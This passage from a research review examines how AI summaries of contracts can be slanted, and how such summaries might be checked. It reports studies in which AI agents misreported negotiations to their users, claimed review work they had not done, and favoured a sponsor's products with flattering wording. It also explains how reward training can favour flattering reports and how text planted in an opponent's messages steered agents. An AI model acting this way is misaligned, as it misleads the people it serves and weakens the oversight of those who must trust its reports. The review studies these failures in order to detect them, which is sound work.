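| Prosecutor | 0.001 ± 0.013 | 0.019 ± 0.039 | −0.093 ± 0.048 | −0.105 ± 0.057 |
| Defense attorney | 0.012 ± 0.022 | 0.041 ± 0.047 | −0.025 ± 0.073 | −0.036 ± 0.057 |
| Blog readers (written by experts) | 0.012 ± 0.033 | 0.041 ± 0.067 | −0.037 ± 0.045 | −0.062 ± 0.045 |

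On facts, the defense attorney's summaries scored 0.011 or 0.022 higher than the prosecutor's, depending on the evaluator. Both differences are smaller than the spreads of the scores they compare. In a decision with 20 favorable facts, including one more would raise the score by 0.05, so the measured slant would be less than half a fact. The experts' summaries, the neutral standard in the early check, had the same average fact scores as the defense attorney's.

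Summaries written with no stated role favored the defense more than summaries written for the defense attorney did. In private law, GPT-4o also rated the no-role summaries as more favorable to the plaintiff than those written for the plaintiff's attorney, but the DeepSeek model rated them as less favorable. These results make it hard to argue that the assigned role determined which facts the models selected.

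The results for the court's reasoning give somewhat better support. The defense attorney's summaries scored almost 0.07 higher than the prosecutor's with both evaluators, although this gap is still only about as large as the spreads. In every comparison of reasoning, summaries written without an assigned role were less favorable to the focal party than the advocates' summaries.

All the reasoning scores in the table are negative, probably because the prosecution won 57% of the criminal cases. A good summary keeps the reasons that decided the case, and those reasons usually favour the winner. A fair summary therefore doesn't always score zero. If the most serious terms of a contract all burden the customer, a fair short summary should score below zero from the customer's point of view.

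Three annotators with Swiss legal training saw a much clearer slant. They judged that all of o1's summaries for defense attorneys favored the defense, compared with fewer than 20% of its summaries for prosecutors. However, they read summaries of only ten cases, five of them criminal. Their agreement was moderate for criminal cases (0.47, where 1 is perfect) and weaker for private ones (0.28).

The annotators may have noticed slant that the score misses, since it counts the facts in a summary but ignores their order, their emphasis and the arguments around them. They may also have been influenced by the advocate's style, which is easy to recognize. For contracts, the small human comparison is a reason to have people read summaries for slant instead of relying on a count of included terms.

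### Roles that a model infers

Cho and colleagues warn that, even when nobody assigns a role, models could infer a user's legal role from context or earlier conversations and adjust their summaries to suit it. They call this "stakeholder drift bias", but they did not test it.

Related behaviour occurs in product recommendations. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as flight-booking assistants for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight 64.1% of the time when details in the request suggested a well-off user, and 48.6% when they suggested a disadvantaged one. Both groups asked for the same service, and the company had not told the models to treat them differently.

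Models are also poor at inferring what users want. In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), they correctly inferred 48.9% of preferences that fit a common stereotype, but 33.0% of those that went against it. Accuracy was 17.5% when the models had to tell other people's preferences from the user's own. This could matter for contracts, because a signer may paste in emails from the other party along with the draft, and the model could mistake that party's preferences for the signer's. Similarly, a property manager who usually asks for advice on protecting landlords might get a lease summary that favours the landlord and forward it to the tenant.

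### Slant in ordinary news summaries

Even when a model isn't given a role, it has to decide what to emphasize. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) studied framing, which is the choice of emphasis, order, tone and wording among statements that may all be true. They examined 15,499 summaries that 27 systems wrote of BBC news articles, each summary meant to be one sentence long. For an article on mislabeled meat in South Africa, the human-written summary named the animals involved and cited a study, while one system's summary instead described "a growing scandal".

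A jury of three models labeled each summary as framed or not framed by majority vote. An expert then labeled 320 of the summaries, consulting a second expert when in doubt. The experts found framing in 77.8% of the summaries that the jury had called framed, and in 16.3% of those it had called not framed. Pastorino and Moosavi used these rates to correct the jury's verdicts. If p is the share that the jury called framed, then:

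Estimated framing rate = 0.778p + 0.163(1 − p)

By this estimate, people framed about 53% of their summaries of political news and 31% of those on health and science. Larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude often exceeded these rates, and nearly all did so for political news. Models trained further on the same collection of BBC summaries framed less than their base versions, so a developer may be able to reduce framing through training.

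The correction is based only on model-written summaries, so it may not suit human-written ones. The models are also several generations old, and the label doesn't identify who benefits from the framing. Calling something a scandal makes a story more dramatic, but a contract summary could make the terms sound reassuring instead. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that a plain request for a summary produces a neutral one, but no reason to think the slant would favor the party that drafted the contract.

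### The interest of whoever supplies the summary

The business that supplies a summary may benefit when the reader signs. In a blog post for senders, Docusign promises that its AI features for signers will lead to "faster completion and a higher conversion rate". A higher conversion rate means that more recipients sign the agreement. On a release page, Docusign (2026) also tells senders that the new experience will help them "drive conversion".

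Choosing a summarizer by how many people sign could produce slanted summaries without anyone intending it. Suppose a company tests two versions on 1,000 people each. One version mentions the deadline for stopping a renewal, and 800 people sign. The other omits it, and 840 sign. If the company picks the version with more signatures, it will adopt the less complete one, even if none of its engineers considered the deadline.

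Nothing in Docusign's marketing shows that it chooses summaries this way or that its summaries are slanted, and a rise in completed agreements would not show it either. Docusign says confusion makes people hesitate and sometimes abandon an agreement. A faithful summary could help those people sign a deal that suits them. Docusign also has reason to avoid slant, because a signer who feels misled may dispute the contract and blame the service.

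A better test would compare ordinary contracts with unusually harsh ones. A faithful summary should lead some people to refuse a harsh contract they would otherwise have signed unread. If summaries increased signatures as much for harsh contracts as for ordinary ones, that would be a warning sign. Docusign does not appear to have published such a comparison.

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that AI developers owe their users loyalty, and that a conflict of interest breaches this duty whether or not it causes harm. Correcting a system's outputs doesn't remove the conflict, because the developer still has the same incentive. The argument concerns developers who profit from keeping users engaged, and a court might not accept that a signing service owes signers the same duty. It is still a reason for independent review before anyone has found a slanted summary, though reviewers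 would have to examine the summaries to know whether they are slanted.

The flight-booking experiment shows that many models will act in a supplier's interest if asked. The instructions encouraged but did not require models to favour sponsoring airlines. Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost almost twice as much. Wu and colleagues report that models rarely lied about a flight's features and more often used flattering descriptions. Some left out prices when the comparison was unfavourable. Grok 4.1 embellished the sponsored option in 96% of trials.

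A supplier could probably get many current models to write slanted contract summaries that contain no false statements. But models differed widely in their flight recommendations, and Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight only 28% of the time.

Users may also be able to counter a supplier's instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a request of about thirty tokens defeated sponsored recommendations in 12 models. Making such a request is easier for someone who pastes a contract into their own chatbot than for someone shown a finished summary on a signing screen.

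### Agents that report on their own deals

An AI agent that summarizes a contract it has negotiated is also reporting on its own performance. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely. If the reward depends on a person or another model approving the agent's report, a report that flatters the agent may earn a higher reward than an honest one.

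Suppose a grader approves 60% of honest reports of disappointing deals and 90% of flattering ones. An approved report earns a reward of 1. The grader also checks the negotiation record and catches a share q of the flattering reports, which then earn nothing. The average rewards are:

Honest report = 0.6

Flattering report = 0.9(1 − q)

Training favors flattery unless q is above one-third. The numbers are invented, but they show that occasional checks may not be enough for training to favor honesty.

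Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, propose a similar explanation for false reports of completed work. They note that OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. They also suggest that if training tasks are so easy that the agent always does what it reports, the agent may never learn the difference between finishing a task and claiming to have finished it. They did not test either explanation.

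In one study, twelve models reviewed collections of files in five scenarios and had to report the scope of their review. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. Of these incomplete reviews, 80.4% had a misleading report, which either claimed full coverage or failed to disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

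These rates come from tasks designed to require thorough reading, so they should not be taken as typical. The rate was lower in real coding sessions. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of 435 reports. In a separate set of claims that agents had admitted were wrong, 69.3% overstated the success of the task. In the user complaints covered by *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), false accounts of an agent's actions made up 10.3% of reported failures.

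The closest evidence to a contract negotiation comes from *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). Eight models played seven bargaining games, such as agreeing on the price of a used car or the rate and length of a service contract. A simulated user could talk to the agent and had to approve the final deal, but could not see the messages it exchanged with the other agent. The user depended on the agent's account, much like someone who reads only a summary.

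AI agents misreported the negotiation to their users in 13.0% of runs, either by contradicting the record or by leaving out an important alternative. The rate ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5. In one game, an agent urged its user to accept, claiming that the seller would not lower the price, although the seller had never said so. In another, an agent told its user that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system".

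It isn't clear that a desire for approval caused these errors. Misreporting had almost no correlation with the payout the agent obtained (0.03). Agents misbehaved in 8.6% of runs with a user who always answered "I'll leave it to you", compared with 14.3% with a fully involved user. These figures cover invented actions and false urgency as well as misreporting. An agent has little to gain by persuading someone who leaves every decision to it, so some of the false reports may be plain mistakes. They could also come from a habit learned in training that persists where it serves no purpose, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

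An honest summary of a deal negotiated by an AI agent would often have to include the agent's own failures. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 openly available models in simulated consumer negotiations, including refunds and sales. Of the agreements they reached, 48% involved at least one breach of duty to the principal, such as accepting terms below the principal's limit, exceeding the agent's authority or revealing a secret. The share ranged from 18% to 96% across models.

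Direct misstatements to the principal were less common. In 0% to 27% of episodes, the agents asked for approval of an amount the other side had not offered. The rate was at most 7% for every model except the small gpt-oss-20b. Some of these requests may have been legitimate, because an agent can ask whether to propose a new figure. Liu ran the models with little or no reasoning, so higher reasoning settings might give different results.

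Other evidence gives reason to doubt that agents will routinely flatter their own deals. The researchers found no unfaithful claims in most of the coding reports, and agents in the bargaining games gave an accurate account in most runs. Comparing a report with the record of the agent's actions can also reveal false claims. A detector built by Yang and colleagues found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. If a grader could catch flattering reports of deals at that rate, the average reward for flattery in the earlier example would fall from 0.9 to about 0.12. However, an agent trained against such a detector might learn to make the kinds of false claims it misses.

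None of these studies measured how accurately an agent summarizes a complete contract it negotiated. The bargaining games had only a few terms, and a user could ask about each one. A long contract gives an agent many more opportunities to report the price it won and omit the liability cap it accepted in return.

### Contracts written with the summarizer in mind

The other party might also draft a contract expecting the signer to read only an AI summary. Drafters have long placed unwelcome terms where hurried people are unlikely to notice them. If signers rely on summaries, drafters also have a reason to consider what a model is likely to leave out.

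A contract could also contain text meant to instruct the software rather than to set a term between the parties. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The model receives its instructions and the contract as one input, so it may treat words from the contract as a command.

In the simulated consumer negotiations, models followed instructions planted in the other side's messages in 5% to 57% of the episodes that contained them. These instructions reduced the share of episodes handled correctly and without a breach by an average of 12 percentage points, and all 17 models did worse. The instructions were to reveal private information or accept immediately, not to write a more favourable summary, and they appeared in messages rather than in a contract. The experiment shows that an opponent's text can steer an agent, but the rates may be quite different for a tool that only summarizes.

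If a drafter put an instruction to the summarizing software in a contract, it would remain in the signed document, where the other party could later find it, and the drafter would struggle to explain it innocently. It would be much harder to prove that a drafter had deliberately worded a term so that a model would overlook it, because the same wording could be ordinary legal style. The signer would still receive a summary that favors the drafter, even if the summarizer's supplier had no interest in the deal and the model had no assigned role.

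## How a summary's wording changes what readers accept

People can choose differently when the same options are described in different words. In the classic demonstration, published in 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One program would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same programs by how many people would die, most people chose the gamble.

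The writer of a contract summary has similar freedom. Here are three invented summaries of how the sample agreement renews (terms 3 and 4):

| Summary | What stands out | What stays in the background |
|---|---|---|
| "Your software keeps running for another 12 months after the first 24, with nothing for you to do. If you'd rather stop, give 90 days' notice." | Convenience | The cost of another year |
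| "After 24 months, the agreement renews automatically for 12 months unless the customer gives 90 days' notice." | The rule itself | The cost of another year |
| "Unless you give notice at least 90 days before the 24 months end, you must pay for another 12 months, which costs $48,000 at the current price." | The cost of forgetting | The customer gets the software for that money |

Each summary reports both terms correctly, so all three would get the same precision and recall. They would also get the same favorability score, because it ignores tone. The best summary depends on the reader. The customer with a two-year project needs the third, while a company that expects to keep the software for many years might find it needlessly alarming.

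The third summary also includes the result of a multiplication that readers of the other two must do themselves. If fewer people signed after reading it, the number could be the reason as much as the tone. The main experiments on AI summaries have the same ambiguity, because they change both what a summary reports and how it sounds.

### How often AI summaries change the tone

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured how often models change the tone of a text when they summarize it. They used 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o-mini labeled each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral, which gives the first of two scores:

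Framing-change fraction = summaries whose label differs from the source's / all summaries

The second score measures whether a summary concentrates on the start of the text. The researchers split each source into thirds and calculated how similar in meaning each third was to the summary, on a scale where 1 is the closest match:

Primacy score = summaries more similar to the first third than to the middle third, by over 0.05 / all summaries

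| Model | Tone changed, reviews | Tone changed, interviews | Primacy, reviews | Primacy, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |

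The July 2025 draft of this study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, gives averages of 21.86% for changes of tone and 5.94% for primacy, while the published version gives 26.42% and 10.12%. The whole difference comes from Qwen3 and Gemma 3, which the researchers added at a reviewer's request. These two newer models changed the tone in about 36% of summaries, compared with 22% for the other four, so the problem did not shrink from one generation to the next. But all six models are now old, and most are small, so the rates for current leading models could be quite different.

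Some of the measured changes are probably labeling mistakes. Alessa and colleagues told peer reviewers that GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the buyers' star ratings for 92% of 500 reviews. If it mislabeled 8% of the sources and 8% of the summaries independently, about 15% of the pairs would show a false change of tone, which is as high as three of the models' scores on reviews. The real share of false changes is likely lower, because a labeler that misreads a review may well misread its summary in the same way.

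Other changes are real but reasonable. One customer praised a Samsung tablet, then complained about its storage and returned it. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary mentioned the customization options and apps, then the complaints and the return. GPT-4o-mini labeled the review neutral and the summary negative, so the study counted this as a change of tone, but a shopper would learn the main point from either. A peer reviewer objected that some shifts in tone may be ordinary editorial judgment, and that the study had no human summaries for comparison.

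The primacy score would matter for contracts if models neglected the later clauses. In the sample agreement, the length and price come first and data reuse comes last. However, the score leaves out the final third of the text, and the researchers themselves call the 0.05 threshold a simple heuristic. They defended the measure by arguing that every part of an interview is equally valid. The editor handling the paper disagreed, because summaries would then have no purpose. The same objection applies to contracts, since the opening clauses often contain the main terms.

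### Buying after reading a summary

The study's best-known result comes from an experiment in which 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, participants said they would buy the product in 83.7% of cases after reading the summaries and in 52.3% after reading the originals. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading the summaries.

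The summaries in this experiment were not typical. Alessa and colleagues told reviewers that the original reviews were neutral or negative and that the model had wrongly made them positive. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* adds that the researchers chose examples with extreme changes. The experiment therefore measures the effect of summaries that get a review's verdict wrong, which is closer to misstating a contract term than to rewording it.

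The same article opens with the claim that customers are 32% more likely to buy after reading a chatbot's summary. The difference is about 31 percentage points, a relative increase of 60%, and it applies only to the selected examples. In the July draft, 3.7% to 4.0% of each model's review summaries turned positive. If each of these raised purchases by 31 points, the average increase across all summaries would be a little over one point. Summaries that toned down a positive review were more common, at 6.2% to 7.4% for three of the models and 21.2% for Phi-3-mini, and would offset some or all of that increase.

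The significance test also overstates the certainty of the result, because it counted several choices by each person as separate observations, and one person's choices tend to resemble each other. The test must have done this, because its chi-squared value of 78 is larger than the number of participants. The difference is so large that it would probably still be significant under a stricter test.

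### Attempts to keep the original tone

Alessa and colleagues tested 18 ways to reduce these problems, as well as the hallucinations they had found in a separate test on news. The table shows the main results for Llama-3-8B on product reviews. Coverage is the summary's average similarity to the three parts of the source, so higher is better. Lower is better in the other two columns.

| Method | Coverage | Primacy | Tone changed |
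|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.843 | 7.0% | 14.5% |
| Summarize each third separately, at equal length | 0.910 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Adjust the randomness of word choice during writing | 0.902 | 15.5% | 13.8% |
| Shuffle the source's sentences | 0.891 | 11.5% | 21.2% |
| Make negative words less likely | 0.858 | 18.4% | 13.6% |
| Tell the model to avoid bias and keep the tone | 0.889 | 22.9% | 15.2% |

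No method reduced changes of tone by even one percentage point, and every method made the primacy score worse. Giving each third of the text equal space doubled the primacy score, which is odd and suggests the score may not measure what it is meant to. An instruction to avoid bias, the easiest fix for an ordinary user, slightly increased changes of tone for reviews and reduced them from 21.9% to 21.0% for interviews.

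The most successful method for tone would be a poor choice for contracts because it makes negative words less likely, and a contract summary needs words such as "penalty" and "lose" to warn the reader. A tool that avoided them would write summaries more like the first of the three renewal summaries.

### Reading the summary before or after the source

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested whether people trust an AI summary or the reviews it summarizes when they see both. They preregistered their hypotheses and recruited 278 US adults. Participants imagined that a friend had asked them to buy a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags from Amazon. They first saw each product's description. Half then read an AI summary followed by four customer reviews, and the other half read the reviews first. After each step, they rated the product and their likelihood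 of buying it on five-point scales.

The researchers took Amazon's AI summaries and wrote opposite versions by hand, changing "easy to set up" to "hard to set up", for example. They paired positive and negative summaries with positive and negative reviews in every combination, so the summary contradicted the reviews about half the time.

On average, a summary moved people's opinion of the product by 0.64 points in its own direction, and their likelihood of buying by 0.61. These averages hide large differences. The published regression coefficients give the following shifts in opinion for someone with an average earlier rating:

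| When people read the AI summary | Positive summary | Negative summary |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reviews | 0.30 points | 1.48 points |
| After the reviews | 0.16 points | 0.62 points |

The likelihood of buying followed the same pattern. Part of the gap between positive and negative summaries may come from the rating scale. If an attractive description had already led to a rating of four out of five, a positive summary could raise it by only one point, while a negative one could lower it by three.

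Customer reviews had about the same effect whether people read them before or after the AI summary, so reviews could correct a summary people had already read. When the two conflicted, the reviews' influence on opinion rose by 0.67 points and the summary's by only 0.08. Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that people would side with the summary.

Participants did not always notice what had influenced them. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the AI summary had moved their rating further. The reverse happened in only about 5%. These rankings don't show exactly what participants thought had influenced them, since someone can find a source unhelpful and still know that it changed their mind. Even so, a signer's statement that they "only glanced at the summary" is weak evidence that the summary had no effect.

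Summaries had the most influence in this experiment when people read them first, and many people will read the summary before the contract on a signing screen. Negative summaries also had a stronger effect than positive ones, which suggests that removing a warning from a contract summary could change more decisions than adding a reassuring phrase.

### Real purchases of expensive cars

Both experiments used mostly cheap products and asked people what they would do. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues observed real decisions about cars with an average price of about $62,000. They worked with an online car marketplace in Asia from November 2024 to August 2025 and randomly assigned 152,634 users to seven groups. One group saw no review summary. The other six saw a summary that listed either strengths and weaknesses or only strengths, with an AI label, a human editor's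 label or no label.

The groups were of similar size, so the numbers of purchases are roughly comparable. The group without a summary made 60.

| Label on the summary | Purchases, strengths and weaknesses | Purchases, strengths only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 85 |
| "Human Editor-Generated" | 97 | 110 |
| "AI-Generated" | 38 | 87 |

Without an AI label, leaving out the cars' weaknesses made no statistically clear difference to purchases. With the label, summaries that listed only strengths led to more than twice as many purchases as balanced ones. But the balanced AI summaries attracted the most appointments with dealers, so they seem to have interested people in the cars before putting them off buying.

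Choi and colleagues suggest that people expect an AI to have processed many reviews, which makes any weakness it reports look widespread. The drop in purchases was steeper for cars with more reviews, which fits this explanation. However, no more than 0.16% of the cases in any group led to a purchase, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

People took the weaknesses seriously when real money was at stake, which is encouraging for someone about to sign a contract. But the result also strengthens the earlier concern about choosing summaries by how many people sign.

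### Simplified terms and trust

The closest research on contracts measured trust. Tari Dagogo-Jack and Tim Samples of the University of Georgia showed people terms of use with or without plain-language summaries in five studies described in Terry College of Business' *Do you trust me now?*. They asked participants how well they understood the terms, how much they trusted the company and how comfortable they felt sharing personal information with it.

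People put more trust in companies that provided summaries and were more willing to share data with them, partly because they took the summaries as a sign that the company was on their side. But the summaries also helped people understand the terms, some of which gave them good reason to distrust the company. Dagogo-Jack gives the example of a company that takes users' data, uses it however it likes and leaves them no legal recourse.

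The second effect depends on what the summary reveals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that offering any summary raises trust by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and that learning about a harsh data clause lowers it by 25. A company with such a clause would lose 15 points of trust by offering a faithful summary, but gain 10 by offering one that left the clause out. Samples and Dagogo-Jack warn of "privacy washing", in which friendly summaries make people feel that a company will handle their data well when it may not.

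The university's article gives no effect sizes, so it does not show which effect was larger. The studies concern summaries that the company offers alongside its own terms. If the summary comes from a signing service or the reader's own chatbot, the reader may give the other party less credit for it, but the effect of understanding the terms should remain.

### Asking a model whether to sign

Some people will also ask an AI whether to accept the deal, and the wording of their question can affect the answer. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, finance, careers and legal or consumer rights, such as whether to pursue a remedy against a company. Each scenario had versions that gave either the chance of success ("60% chance of a favorable outcome") or the matching chance of failure ("40% chance of not achieving the favorable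 outcome"). Seven models had to recommend the action, advise against it or answer "uncertain".

The recommendation differed between the two versions in 32.4% of cases. The rate ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-5 at 33.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 22.8%. Only 0.63% of cases were complete reversals between yes and no. In the most common change, the recommendation was uncertain when the text gave the chance of success and against the action when the text gave the chance of failure.

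Random variation explains only a small part of this. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the same question in conversational wording to three of the models, the answers differed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% between the two versions. The wording also affected the models' ratings of an action's risk more when success was unlikely.

The study did not include questions about signing contracts, but people could ask similar ones. A customer who sees a 20% chance of missing the renewal deadline could tell a chatbot, "There's an 80% chance I'll cancel in time," or "There's a 20% chance I'll get stuck with another year." Someone who has just read a summary may borrow its wording for the question, and the summary would then affect the chatbot as well as the reader.

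Stating both probabilities reduced the share of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the level of random variation. Instructing the models to consider the underlying probabilities reduced it only to 22.8%. The researchers did not test whether the recommendations were right.

A summary can follow the same principle by giving both sides of a term: "The software continues for another 12 months, at a cost of $48,000 at the current price, unless you give notice at least 90 days before the 24 months end." It is about as long as the third renewal summary and includes both what the reader would pay and what they would get. Nobody seems to have tested whether this wording makes signers' decisions more consistent, and it would not help with terms that a summary omits.

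The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) found in an experiment with 3,793 adults that AI advice could also reduce the effect of several known biases, such as the tendency to continue with something because of the money already spent on it. The benefit depended on the bias and on how the AI presented its advice. The experiment did not cover the difference between gains and losses.

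### From products to contracts

None of these experiments changed only the wording of a contract summary and counted how many people signed. The product results are a guide to contracts only if several conditions hold, and some of these seem more likely to hold than others.

For the findings on reviews to apply to contracts, AI summaries would have to change the tone of contracts as they do with reviews. This is hard to judge from the existing rates, because a review has an opinion to preserve and a contract is mostly neutral. The framing-change fraction could count any summary with a clear warning as a change of tone, including the one that best serves the customer with the two-year contract. AI summaries are still likely to soften the wording in some cases, since plain-language rewrites have already turned strict duties into something closer to advice.

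Readers would also have to act on the wording when the stakes are high. Alessa suggested to UC San Diego that the effect could be much more extreme then. The car experiment gives only partial support, because what the summary included had a large effect on purchases when the summary had an AI label but no clear effect without one.

For a summary's wording to change what readers accept, the impression it gives would have to persist after they read the source text. That is probably a greater risk with contracts than with product reviews. Four customer reviews are short and easy to understand, so people could use them to correct a misleading summary, but people took in very little of the long bank agreement mentioned earlier. A signer who opens the contract after reading a reassuring summary may find nothing that clearly contradicts it.

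Finally, a summary's wording can change what readers accept only if they are free to refuse. A shopper can easily choose another headlamp, but a tenant who has already given up their old apartment will probably sign almost any ordinary lease. For people with little choice, the wording may matter more after signing. Someone who read that the software "keeps running" with nothing for them to do has little reason to put the notice deadline in their calendar.

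The size of the effect also depends on who chooses the wording. Accidental changes of tone go in both directions and may largely cancel out across many summaries. But if a supplier shows every signer the convenience version, the changes don't cancel out because they all go in the same direction.

Researchers could test the three renewal summaries directly by showing each signer one at random, keeping everything else the same and comparing how many people sign. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the signing rate from 80% to 75%, they would need about 1,090 people in each group, far more than the 70 in the review experiment. They should also ask the signers a few weeks later what the notice deadline is, because a wording that doesn't change how many people sign could still cost some customers $48,000.

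## Checking a summary against the contract

A signer can check a statement in a summary by comparing it with the clause it describes. According to the AI summary scored earlier, the customer in the sample agreement may leave after any price rise. Term 6 allows this only if the rise exceeds 5%, so reading that clause exposes the distortion. An invented term is nearly as easy to catch if the tool must cite a supporting clause, because the cited clause will not support the statement.

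The same summary left out the notice deadline, the exception to the liability cap and the reuse of data, and the customer cannot tell this from the summary alone. To find these omissions, the customer must either check every clause of the contract against the summary or already know what such contracts often include, such as a notice deadline, and search for it. Checking the summary's seven statements takes seven comparisons however long the contract is, but searching for omissions takes more work as the contract gets longer.

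### Models are poor at noticing gaps

A model checking a summary against a contract may fail to notice what the summary lacks. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines missing, and asked which lines were gone. On poems, three of the models had F1 scores of 30, 33 and 74 out of 100. When the researchers inserted lines from elsewhere instead, all three scored about 99.5.

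Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each word to the others, because a missing line leaves nothing to attend to. Marking each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average, which supports this explanation, but a checker can't mark the gaps without already knowing where they are.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports the same weakness in a task closer to checking a summary. The researchers made flawed copies of medical consultation notes by removing, adding or altering one fact. Models acting as judges then scored each flawed copy and its correct version. With ties counted as half, eight judge designs ranked the flawed copy lower in 79% to 94% of pairs with added or altered facts, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with omissions, where guessing would give 50%.

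Telling the judge to look for omissions mostly made it flag more notes, whether or not anything was missing. One design that also checked for completeness flagged 40% of the notes with omissions and 32% of the complete ones. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), the smaller two of three models found 10% to 15% of the entries missing from lists of answers. The largest found 37.5%, but it also proposed an average of more than five additions to each list that was already complete. If a signer asks a chatbot "Is anything missing?", it may therefore report omissions even when the summary is good.

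*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, but they caught only a quarter to a third of each, so human review doesn't guarantee accuracy either.

### Statements linked to clauses

The simplest checking tool divides the summary into statements and links each to a passage in the contract. The reader then decides whether the passage supports the statement. This catches inventions, as well as distortions where the condition missing from the summary is in the linked passage.

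Linking each statement to its source works less well when the condition is in a different term. If a summary says the supplier's liability is capped, a reader who follows the link to term 7 will find that confirmed, but the exception is in term 8. To catch the omission, the tool would also have to link the clauses that modify term 7, or the reader would have to look for them.

If a summary omits a contract term, it has no link to that term. The reader might still notice the term if it is next to a linked passage, as the notice deadline could be if it follows the renewal clause. Otherwise, a summary with a link after every sentence can look thoroughly checked and still lack the most expensive term. In earlier research on legal summaries, highlighting the source text increased experts' trust and reduced their editing time. More trust is welcome if the summary is complete, but it could also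 discourage readers from searching the contract for omitted terms.

Links from the contract to the summary are more useful for finding omissions than links from the summary to the contract. A tool could list the contract's terms and mark those that no statement in the summary covers. An outline of the kind Ken Adams recommends is a rougher way to see which parts of the contract the summary doesn't mention.

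### A tool for checking deposition summaries

Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, built a prototype that checks whether a summary includes the facts in the source. A deposition is testimony a witness gives under oath before a trial, and its transcript can run to hundreds of pages. The prototype's model lists the facts in the transcript with page and line numbers, then marks each as fully present, partly present or missing in the summary.

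One screen helps a lawyer choose between two summaries. It shows shared facts in green and facts found in only one summary in blue or yellow, and it lists the facts that both leave out. Clicking a citation opens the testimony. A second screen points out missing facts and weak citations in a single summary, and the lawyer makes all the edits. In one example, a summary gives the value of a life insurance policy as $10 million. The cited testimony includes the amount but does not mention life insurance, so the tool marks the citation as insufficient.

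The researchers set up the prototype with nine public transcripts, averaging about 3,760 lines. They report no trial with lawyers and no accuracy figures, so nobody yet knows whether the tool helps people catch more errors. The tool also relies on a model to extract facts from the transcript, and if the model fails to extract a fact, the tool can't report that the summary lacks it.

For a contract, the list would also need some ranking by importance, or the signer would see dozens of unimportant clauses flagged as missing. Farzi and colleagues plan to let users mark facts as vital.

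### A checklist of questions

Someone who knows the type of contract writes a fixed checklist of questions in advance. For a business software contract, the questions might include "How do I stop the renewal, and by when?" and "Which losses does the liability cap not cover?" A model answers each question from the contract and quotes the relevant passage, and the reader compares the answers with the summary.

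Asking about each term on a list catches the omission of any of those terms and many distortions. It can also reveal a missing protection, because "no such clause" is a possible answer. The reader still has to choose a suitable list and verify the most important answers, including negative ones. This method misses terms that nobody thought to ask about, which are most likely to be in unusual clauses.

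A model can also draw up the list itself, much as in the piece-by-piece extraction from court records. In the clinical study, only this approach made omissions detectable in single notes. One version listed the facts of the consultation without seeing the note, removed weak or duplicate facts, and checked the rest one by one. It flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single long prompt with a similar procedure flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively.

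These rates are too low for a signer to rely on a summary because it passed the check. Suppose 400 of 1,000 contract summaries omit a material term, and the single prompt works as well on contracts as it did on clinical notes. It would flag about 148 of the 400, along with 37 of the 600 complete summaries. Of the 815 summaries that pass, 252 would still omit something, so passing lowers the chance of an omission only from 40% to 31%. A flag is more informative, because about four in five flags would be correct.

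A longer list may not solve the problem. A cruder method in the same study checked about 62 facts per consultation and flagged 98.7% of the complete notes, because no real note contains that many facts.

### A second model that reads the contract

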